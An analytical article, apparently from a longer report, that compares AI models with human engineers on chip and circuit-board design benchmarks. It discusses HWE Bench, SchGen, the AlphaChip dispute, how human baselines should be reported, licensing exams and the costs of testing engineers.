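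For a digital chip, engineers can test the logic on an FPGA first. This doesn't test the final chip's timing, power consumption or analog parts, but it can run for hours at a useful speed. Analog circuits may justify a small test chip on a shared wafer. For the largest chips, no cheap physical test covers the whole design. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) states that developing a new chip costs more than $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. Its developers want to replace that process with agents, so they have a reason to choose an expensive example. But even a much smaller project would justify months of simulation before manufacture.

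Physical tests could also improve the benchmarks at a modest price. A benchmark's developers could build a random sample of 20 boards that passed its software checks. The boards would cost $3,560 at $178 per order, and four hours of an engineer's time on each at $100 an hour would add $8,000. If all 20 worked, the failure rate among accepted designs would be below about 14%, with 95% confidence. The faults in any boards that failed would show which checks to add.

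## How do models compare with human engineers on the same work?

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 designed a processor core that ran 42% faster than a well-known core designed by people. In another test, people using a model designed boards about five times as fast as experts working by hand. Neither result shows that a model is a better engineer, because the people and the models didn't do the same work under the same conditions.

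Researchers compare models with people in at least four ways:

- They take a finished human design as a target and measure how close the model's design comes to it.
- They ask experts to judge the model's designs.
- They estimate how long an expert would need for the work and what that would cost.
- They give engineers the same tasks as the model, with the same information, tools and limits, and grade both in the same way.

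Only the last of these is a full human baseline, because it measures what people can do on the test. It is also the least common in hardware design.

### A race against one finished processor

*HWE Bench* (May 2026) tests whether models can design a fast RISC-V processor core. It is separate from the board-design and bug-repair benchmarks of the same name described earlier. It uses formal proofs to reject cores that calculate wrongly, then scores each remaining core by how many CoreMark iterations it would complete per second on an FPGA. CoreMark is the processor test that Verkor's agent also used.

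The human-designed core in the comparison is VexRiscv, which is open source. The table shows each model's best result from up to three runs. The last column divides speed by clock frequency, which shows how much work a core does per clock cycle.

| Design | CoreMark iterations per second | Clock (MHz) | Area (thousand logic elements) | Iterations per second per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 525 | 220 | 5.5 | 2.39 |
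| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 514 | 203 | 10.1 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 462 | 187 | 9.8 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 432 | 201 | 7.8 | 2.15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 396 | 166 | 9.9 | 2.39 |
| VexRiscv (human design) | 370 | 144 | 3.4 | 2.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 355 | 150 | 10.2 | 2.36 |
| Baseline core | 283 | 127 | 9.6 | 2.23 |

GPT-5.5's three runs at extra-high effort averaged 468, so its lead doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the lead comes entirely from a faster clock. VexRiscv does more work per cycle than any of the models' cores, and it is much smaller. Its speed per logic element is about 14% higher than that of GPT-5.5's best core. The benchmark's website also lists a larger area for VexRiscv, 3,957 logic elements, which would make the two about equal on this measure.

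The conditions also differed. The developers say the models design their cores from scratch, but the reported progress starts from the baseline core and covers 15 rounds of changes, so the models probably improved that core. The models' only goal was a high CoreMark speed, while VexRiscv's designers had other goals too and didn't have 15 rounds to tune their core for this test. GPT-5.5 can clearly produce a faster core than a respectable human design when speed is the only goal. Testing whether it can outdo an engineer would require giving the engineer the same baseline core, proofs and number of rounds.

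The TuRTLe leaderboard of HPAI-BSC, a research group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, also compares circuits with finished human designs, but it combines quality and correctness in one number. In the area score, for example, a circuit gets 1 point if it is as small as the human reference and 0 if it fails or is at least twice as large. The final score is the average times 100. A score of 70 could mean that 70% of a model's circuits match the human ones and the rest fail, or that all of them work but are 30% larger.

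A human reference also doesn't show how often people succeed. For example, an engineer who saw only the prompts in *EDA Bench* might well score lower than the benchmark's reference boards.

### Six experts and 500 schematics

In *SchGen*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained open models to turn a request, such as one for a 1.8-volt supply with a test point, into a KiCad schematic. The models write short Python programs that place each part relative to a central one and connect pins by name. Six experts assessed the schematics for 500 requests, using the request, a reference schematic and the datasheets. They accepted any circuit that was electrically equivalent to the reference, and suitable substitute parts where the request didn't name a specific one.

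The best trained model, based on Qwen3.8-27B, produced working circuits for 82.6% of the requests. Without special training, Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 78.4% and GPT-5.5 for 55.0%, using the same kind of program. When these two had to write the KiCad file directly, their rates fell to 14.2% and 2.0%. Each model had one attempt per request.

The experts were unanimous on 478 of the 500 schematics, so their verdicts are fairly consistent, but some of them were co-authors of the paper, and judges who agree can still share a bias. They also didn't judge any schematics that engineers had drawn from the same requests. Some requests are only a sentence long, and an engineer who couldn't ask questions would sometimes get them wrong too. If the researchers had mixed in 50 schematics drawn by engineers without telling the judges, readers would know whether 82.6% is better or worse than a person's score.

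### Where does "37 times faster" come from?

Zou and colleagues reported in early 2026 that PCBSchemaGen needed about 2.4 minutes and $0.07 per schematic with the most cost-efficient model. They wrote that a human expert "typically requires" 1.5 hours for similar work, which is about 37.5 times as long.

The 1.5 hours is an estimate of the typical time, and apparently no experts were timed to produce it. The study included an experienced board designer, but that person's job was to review finished designs (460 in the first version of the paper).

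Zou and colleagues repeated the claim in their July 2026 poster and added that the system was 570 times cheaper. In the poster's table, a Ph.D. graduate takes about two hours per schematic and costs $40. The system would be 50 times faster than a graduate who takes two hours, so the speed claim still uses the older estimate. The cost claim follows from the table, since $40 is about 570 times the system's $0.07, but it assumes a wage of only $20 an hour. At $100 an hour, the system would be almost 2,900 times cheaper.

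Such large ratios say little about how much a company would save, because they count only the model's time. On the poster's 65 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 77.5% of attempts. Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each schematic and redraws the failed ones by hand. The average time per schematic is then

2.4 + 15 + 0.225 × 90 ≈ 38 minutes,

which is 2.4 times as fast as working by hand. Someone also has to lay out the board. For the team's 5-kilowatt power supply, which worked on the first attempt and met its specification, an engineer spent roughly two hours on placement and routing. If the schematic takes 38 minutes instead of 90 and the layout still takes two hours, the whole job gets only about 25% shorter. That would be a welcome saving, but not one that anybody would put on a poster.

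An estimate can also compare two different jobs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* compares the 12 hours that Verkor's agent needed for its processor core with the typical 18 to 36 months for a commercial chip. But a commercial chip usually contains far more than one simple core, and its schedule includes work the agent didn't have to do, such as preparing the chip for manufacturing. A much better comparison would be the time university students take to build a simple core with five pipeline stages, like Verkor's, which they often do as a course project.

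### Engineers against the clock

The closest thing to a human baseline in circuit design is a small timing comparison by Luo and colleagues. Three users worked with SchGen on two boards. They divided each request into blocks, had the model draw a schematic for each block, and merged the results. Three experts did "comparable" design tasks by hand.

| Board | Time with SchGen | Average time by hand | Ratio |
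|---|---|---|---|
| Module with several sensors | 15 minutes | 82 minutes | 5.5 |
| Carbon dioxide monitor | 24 minutes | 128 minutes | 5.3 |

The team had both SchGen boards manufactured. The monitor responded to breath and recorded indoor carbon dioxide for 12 hours. The reported test of the sensor module covers only the gyroscope, although the board also measures pressure, light, sound and magnetic fields. The paper gives no test results for the experts' designs, so it is unclear whether their extra hour produced a better board.

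With three experts, the averages are also uncertain. If the experts' times for the sensor module had a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 21 to 143 minutes. Even 21 minutes is longer than 15, so SchGen probably saved time, but the true ratio could be from 1.4 to 9.5. The comparison is also between people with a model and people without one, so it doesn't show what an agent could do alone.

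*The Power of Large Language Models for Wireless Communication System Development* (2023) describes a better design for such a study. Students at a Chinese university wrote Verilog for the same three FPGA tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without, and the researchers graded their time and the quality of their code. The study grouped undergraduates and postgraduates separately to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the model.

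The weakness was the number of volunteers. Only five undergraduates used ChatGPT, compared with 22 who didn't. If individual times have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ √(1/5 + 1/22) ≈ 0.5 σ.

The groups would have to differ by about one standard deviation before chance became an unlikely explanation. If times typically varied by 20 minutes from student to student, a ten-minute saving would be too small to distinguish from chance. The 2023 version of ChatGPT also has little in common with current agents.

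Larger projects with beginners have no control group working without a model. The competition in *From Prompts to Silicon* grew to 604 participants in 2026, 68.7% of whom had never used Verilog. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding*, the high-school students had a 15-minute introduction and 75 minutes to design their chips. It is hard to believe that they could have done this without a model, so the lack of a control group matters little for the claim that the model made their designs possible. It matters much more for claims about professionals, who can do the work without a model.

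### Google's chip layouts

A long dispute over a program from Google shows how much a comparison with human engineers depends on the human baseline. The program, which isn't a language model, learns by trial and error to place a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, one at a time. A conventional method then places the small logic cells, and the program gets a reward based on estimates of wire length and crowding. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) reported that the program took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in speed, power and area.

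The human layouts came from the engineers who design Google's own AI chips, who had spent several weeks on them with a commercial design tool. Outsiders couldn't inspect the circuits or repeat the engineers' work, so they couldn't confirm that the competition was as strong as it seems. An engineer with a deadline may also stop once a layout meets its targets, while a program keeps shortening the wires. The program would then win on wire length even if the engineer could have matched it with another week.

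In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California San Diego tested the method on public circuits. Markov (2024) reviewed their results and those of an earlier group inside Google, and concluded that the program did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

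Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had handicapped the program. They said the group had not trained it on other chips first, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips, had stopped training too early, and had tested it on older manufacturing processes. These objections are serious because learning from earlier chips was a central part of the method.

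Nature warned readers in September 2023 that critics had questioned the paper's claims. A year later, it published an addendum with more details of the method, and Google released a trained version of the program, now called AlphaChip. Google also reported that AlphaChip had helped lay out three generations of its AI chips, and that in the newest, AlphaChip's layouts had wires on average 6.2% shorter than those of Google's engineers. In 2025, the San Diego group published an updated assessment that included training on other chips, and still found that the best conventional methods did better.

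The dispute over whether AlphaChip beats human experts remains unsettled because the two sides have tested different circuits against different people. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the program is useful to Google. But showing that it beats human experts in general would require a test in which the program and named outside engineers lay out the same public circuits, with the same tools and a time limit agreed in advance.

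### What should a human baseline report?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology, but its rules on human baselines work just as well for circuit design. Under these rules, researchers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, their results, and any important differences between their test and the model's. Those without a human baseline should explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative.

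The table applies these rules to the timing comparison in *SchGen*.

| What to report | What Luo and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Three users with SchGen, three experts by hand |
| Qualifications | The second group were "experts", with no further details |
| Recruitment | Not described, but the paper says it involved no external participants |
| Results | Average times by hand, without individual times or the quality of the designs |
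| Time allowed | No limit given |
| Differences between the tests | The tasks were "comparable" |

The most serious gap is that the tasks are unclear. If the experts' boards had twice as many parts, much of the difference in speed would disappear. The statement about external participants also suggests that the people who used SchGen may have helped develop it, in which case a new user would probably be slower.

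The researchers could fix most of this without recruiting many more people. Six outside engineers could each design both boards, one with SchGen and one by hand. Half would use SchGen for the sensor module and half for the monitor, which would cancel out most of the differences between the boards and between fast and slow engineers. An agent working alone could attempt the same two boards, and judges who didn't know who had designed each board could grade all the results.

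## Why are human engineers rarely tested in the same way?

When engineers discussed EEBench online in September 2026, one participant wondered why people put so much work into measuring language models when nobody had measured human engineers as thoroughly. The participant also asked why nobody had built a similar feedback loop for engineers.

Human engineers are rarely tested this way mainly because an engineer's score applies to one person, while a model's score applies to every copy of the model. But engineers are tested more than the question implies, and they used most of the agents' checks long before agents did.

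### Two copies of the same model

One reply was that engineers are not reproducible, so measuring one accurately is much less useful. The participant objected that a model also gives a slightly different answer every time. The response was that two copies of a model at a low temperature are still far more alike than any two human minds.

Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, but researchers can start a thousand attempts from exactly the same state and measure how much the results vary. They can't do this with an engineer, who will remember choosing a capacitor for EEBench's hold-up task the second time. A company that reads that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3% can also use Astra the same day, but it can't hire a copy of an engineer with the same score.

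This explains why nobody publishes a ranking of individual engineers, but not why researchers so rarely measure engineers in general. Patients aren't reproducible either, yet medical researchers routinely test drugs on samples of them. Suppose engineers' scores on a fixed set of tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average score of 30 engineers then has a standard error of 20 / √30, or about 3.7 points, which is precise enough to place most models above or below the average engineer.

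### What a score costs and who can use it

According to the same reply, testing people would cost at least as much as testing models. It would usually cost much more. Princeton's *HAL*, a leaderboard, lists costs of $11 to $180 for running three leading 2025 agents on a customer-service benchmark. The average US electrical or electronics engineer earned $132,165 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Electrical & electronics engineers*. That is about $64 per working hour, or perhaps $100 with benefits and overheads. At $100 an hour, testing an engineer who spent four hours on each of EEBench's 13 tasks would cost $5,200.

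Writing the tasks and the grader costs more still, but engineers and models could share them.

How often a test result can be used matters more than the price of the test. Suppose an evaluation costs $5,000. If a company evaluates a model and then gives it 100,000 tasks, the evaluation costs 5 cents per task. If it evaluates an engineer who designs ten boards, the evaluation costs $500 per board. Thousands of other companies can also use the model's score, while the engineer's score is useful mainly to their employer.

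This comparison is a little unfair to the engineer, whose skills last for years, while a newer model often replaces the old one within months. If an engineer designs ten boards a year and stays for four years, the evaluation costs $125 per board. Even $500 per board may be reasonable. If a faulty board costs $5,000 in delay and rework, the evaluation pays for itself by preventing one such fault in ten boards.

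Testing 30 engineers at $5,200 each would cost $156,000. That is a lot for a small company like atopile, but not for a large AI developer. The developer could also compare every later model with the same result, as long as the tasks stayed secret. Cost is therefore a good explanation for why EEBench has no human average, but it doesn't explain well why human averages are rare across the field.

### The feedback engineers already get

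Another reply was that people learn differently: models' training text already contains most of the knowledge they need, but they need fast feedback to learn how to use it, while people pick up knowledge and practice together. This is partly right, since reinforcement learning can take thousands of graded attempts, more than any engineer would sit through. But that is a reason to give models faster feedback, and it doesn't mean that engineers get none.

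Engineers were using ERC, DRC and SPICE simulation decades before anyone connected a language model to them. One person in the discussion described designing a board by hand, running DRC, sleeping on it, checking it again and asking a language model to look it over before ordering. Another had ordered three rounds of boards and each time found they had misunderstood a component. At two weeks per round, that took at least six weeks, whereas an agent with a simulator can get through three rounds in minutes.

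Engineers also have design reviews, in which colleagues check a schematic or layout before the next step. A colleague would probably have questioned the regulator that failed at 4.75 volts on the temperature board, which DRC can't do. A colleague can also explain the reason, which helps the engineer with the next board.

The main difference is that engineers don't get a score. A company could count each engineer's ERC errors, but the count would largely measure how often someone runs the check. An engineer who checks a half-finished schematic 20 times a day would look worse than one who waits until the end. If the count affected pay, engineers would run ERC less often and find their mistakes later. Benchmarks for agents avoid this problem when they grade only the final submission.

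### Licences that few hardware designers need

Engineers who want a US licence must pass exams that are at least as demanding as many benchmarks. They usually take one around graduation and another, the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam, after about four years of work. *Squared* (2026), the yearly statistical report from NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, lists 29,838 PE examinees in the 12 months to September 2025. Very few took an exam related to circuit design.

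| PE exam | First-time takers | Passed | Repeat takers | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2,632 | 58% | 1,319 | 41% |
| Electronics, controls and communications | 172 | 69% | 24 | 38% |
| Computer engineering | 21 | 67% | 5 | 0% |

The power exam is mostly for people who work on electricity supply. The other two exams had a total of 193 first-time takers, while Data USA counts about 279,000 electrical and electronics engineers. If 193 people took one of these two exams for the first time each year, about 7,700 would do so over 40 years, the length of a career. That is less than 3% of those engineers.

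The two exams each have 85 questions and last 8.5 hours, according to NCEES's *PE Electrical and Computer*. That leaves six minutes per question, enough to calculate the size of a capacitor but not to design a board. NCEES says the exam tests for a minimum level of competency. A pass is therefore some evidence of a person's knowledge, much as correct answers to *PCB-Bench*'s multiple-choice questions are for a model, but little evidence of how well that person designs.

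Pass rates across all PE exams are highest for people with four years' experience and lower for those with more. Engineers presumably don't get worse at their jobs after four years. Those who take the exam later may have forgotten more of what they learned at university, or may differ in some other way. Even so, an exam on which more experienced engineers do worse seems a poor way to measure professional skill.

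Few hardware designers take the exam because the law rarely requires it. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts companies and their employees from licensing when they design products the company makes, explicitly including hardware and semiconductor devices. The exemption doesn't cover people who offer engineering services to the public, so a freelance board designer may need a licence that an employee of a chip maker doesn't.

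The National Society of Professional Engineers' page *Professional licensing exemptions* reports that 53 US states and territories have some kind of licensing exemption. The exemptions differ, and the older *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* counts 14 states without one for industry. Overall, only 19.1% of workers in architecture and engineering had a licence, compared with 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The engineering figure includes architects and civil engineers, who need licences more often, so the share among circuit designers is probably lower.

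An exam with few candidates is hard to finance. At the current fee of $400, the 26 people who took the computer engineering exam would have paid $10,400, which would have to pay for writing and checking 85 questions. NCEES has already dropped an exam in software engineering, which struggled to attract candidates, according to NSPE's *Most Popular PE Exams and Pass Rates* (2018). One set of NCEES figures lists only 16 first-time takers for it.

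### A sample of the job

Some employers give applicants a small piece of the job to do, such as finding the faults in a schematic. Psychologists call this a work-sample test, and it is the closest thing in hiring to an agent benchmark. They measure its usefulness by its validity, the correlation between people's test scores and their job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

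In *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They put the validity of work samples at 0.54, the highest of any single method. Combining work samples with a test of general mental ability raised the validity to 0.63.

These figures were probably too high. A company normally learns how well people perform only if it hires them. If it hires only those with high scores, the remaining scores are all similar and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this with

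r_c = r u / √(1 + r² (u² − 1)),

where r is the observed correlation and u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among employees. If r is 0.33 and u is 1.5, for example, the corrected value is 0.46.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that earlier researchers applied such corrections too widely. Many studies tested people who already had the job and had often been hired without the test, so there was little to correct. They estimate a validity of 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method. Other psychologists dispute their reasoning, so the true figure for work samples may lie between 0.33 and 0.54.

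A simple way to compare the two estimates is to pick two applicants at random and ask how often the one with the higher score would do the job better. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the answer is

½ + arcsin(r) / π,

which gives 68% for a validity of 0.54 and 61% for 0.33. Tossing a coin gives 50%.

Even a validity of 0.33 can be worth paying for. Suppose a company tests three applicants and hires the best. The highest of three scores is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If one standard deviation of performance is worth 40% of the average engineer's salary, or about $52,900 a year, the expected gain over hiring at random is

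0.33 × 0.85 × $52,900 ≈ $14,800 a year.

Testing all three applicants at $5,200 each costs $15,600, which the company recovers in just over a year. A company that already interviews well would gain less, because the interview and the test would often lead to the same choice. A two-hour exercise might provide much of the benefit for a small part of the cost, and applicants are far more likely to agree to it than to a week of unpaid work.

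Neither estimate is specific to hardware. The research covers many occupations and usually measures performance by supervisors' ratings, not the share of boards that worked. Sackett and colleagues also warn in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that validity varies between settings and that employers should look at more than average validity.

### Was one programmer really 28 times as fast?

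Researchers have timed programmers since the 1960s. In 1968, Harold Sackman and two colleagues published an experiment in which 12 experienced programmers wrote and debugged the same programs. The fastest took 6 hours to debug one program, an interpreter for algebraic equations, and the slowest took 170. People have quoted this ratio of 28 to 1 ever since as the difference between good and bad programmers.

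However, the programmers hadn't worked under the same conditions. The experiment was meant to compare people who used a computer interactively with people who had to wait for their results, and the programmers didn't all use the same kind of programming language. Part of the 28-fold difference therefore came from their tools. Later analyses compared groups of fast and slow programmers under equal conditions and found that the fast groups were a few times faster.

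Comparing the slowest person with the fastest is also a bad way to measure variation, because the ratio grows with the number of people. Suppose about two thirds of people take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as the typical person. The slowest would typically take about 7 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, and about 20 times as long in a group of 100 from the same population.

A single engineer is a poor baseline for hardware benchmarks. With that much variation, a model that took as long as the typical engineer could easily seem almost twice as fast as one volunteer and little more than half as fast as another.

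### Chips that work the first time

In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who worked on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which summarizes the same survey, reports 320 participants on chip projects, so 5% is only about 16 people. The drop since 2024 is probably real, since Siemens EDA recruited participants in a similar way both times. Comparisons with earlier surveys are less reliable. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) called the 2024 rate the lowest in two decades, but the company's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) now warns against direct comparisons with surveys before 2024, which recruited participants from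 industry mailing lists. Siemens EDA also sells software for finding such faults, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

The 5% is a pass rate for projects, not for individual engineers. Suppose 58 people work on a chip and each has a 95% chance of finishing their part without a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, all 58 parts are right only about 5% of the time. A team made up entirely of very good engineers would therefore still usually need a second version of the chip.

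Testing individual engineers also wouldn't predict failures that occur when good parts are combined. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products in which every block is correct and the formal proofs pass, but the chip fails because of how its hardware, software and power supply interact. Separate teams often own these parts, and they may not have written down their assumptions about each other's parts.

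For the same reasons, comparing this 5% with the 25.0% of agents' digital designs that qualified in Wong's benchmark doesn't show that agents are better than professionals. The agents' work ended with a layout, which nobody manufactured, while many of the survey's participants work on processors and AI accelerators.

### Why engineers might say no

At four hours each, EEBench's 13 tasks would take an engineer 52 hours, which is more than a normal working week. An agent can work on all of them at once. Because engineers get tired, researchers would have to spread the test over several days, and participants could look things up or talk to each other in the evenings. The PE exam deals with this by fitting everything into one day, with a 50-minute break and a nondisclosure agreement at the start.

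People also remember tasks they have seen, so each engineer needs new ones for every attempt. On the power exam, 41% of repeat takers passed, compared with 58% of first-time takers. Repeat takers have normally failed the exam before, so the two groups weren't equally good to begin with, and the lower pass rate doesn't show that practice doesn't help.

It is harder to recruit a representative group of engineers than a large enough one. Engineers who volunteer for a public test are probably more confident than average, and the best may be too busy. A company could tell its staff to take part, but an employee can't easily refuse a manager, and a bad result could affect pay or promotion. Researchers can avoid much of this by paying outside engineers and publishing only anonymous results, although colleagues will still guess who scored lowest if there are only five participants, all from one small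 company.

Employment law adds another constraint when a company uses the score to hire or promote people, though not when it rejects a model such as GPT-5.5. In the United States, if a test rejects one sex or ethnic group much more often than another, the employer may have to show that the test is related to the job. Many psychologists believed that giving less weight to tests of general mental ability could make hiring fairer, but would make predictions of job performance much less accurate. Berry, Lievens and colleagues re-examine this trade-off in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, because employers would lose less accuracy if earlier researchers overestimated how well those tests predict performance.

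The best evidence of an engineer's skill would be the boards they have designed and how many revisions each one needed. But those designs usually belong to the employer, which has little reason to publish them. It has even less reason to publish a list of its best engineers, because competitors would try to hire them.

### What a common test would need

A shared test would give engineers and agents the same tasks and grader, as any full human baseline does. But some other conditions have to differ, because people and models get unfair advantages in different ways.

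| Problem | Precaution for engineers | Precaution for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the task already | New tasks, and a promise not to share them | Private tasks written after the model's training |
| Unfamiliar tools | Practice time, or a choice of design program | A harness that suits the model |
| Running out of time | Paid sessions over several days | Generous limits, and a count of attempts that hit them |
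| Choosing favourable results | Results from everyone who started | Results from every run |
| Outside help | A clear rule on the use of AI | A clear rule on web access and human hints |

The hardest rule to get right is whether engineers may use AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, although only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their work. Banning AI would show what engineers can do alone, but fewer and fewer of them work that way, while allowing it would measure engineers and their models together. A good test would therefore have three groups: engineers without AI, engineers with AI, and agents on their own. With ten engineers in each of the first two groups, at $5,200 per person, their time would cost $104,000.

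The test should also include work that current benchmarks leave out, such as asking a customer what a requirement means or finding the fault on a board that doesn't start. Otherwise the engineers would lose points for being slow at calculations and get no credit for much of what their employers pay them to do.

Testing engineers on the same tasks as models would help employers learn which tasks they can hand to an agent. Self-taught engineers might benefit too, because a good score could make up for a missing degree. Benchmark makers could use the engineers' results to find tasks that depend on unstated limits. Slow but careful engineers could lose out if companies looked only at speed, and all engineers have some reason to be wary, because an employer might use the results to justify replacing them. AI developers would gain a strong advertisement if their models won, so they shouldn't choose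 the tasks or recruit the engineers.

NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for an end to the licensing exemptions, arguing that anyone who makes decisions about public safety should have an enforceable duty to put safety first. The argument is good for the power supply of a medical device but weak for an earring with 45 LEDs. Licensed engineers, whom NSPE represents, would also gain if the law reserved more work for them, while small hardware companies would have to pay for it. The exam doesn't involve designing anything, so it isn't clear that requiring it would keep many bad designs off the market.
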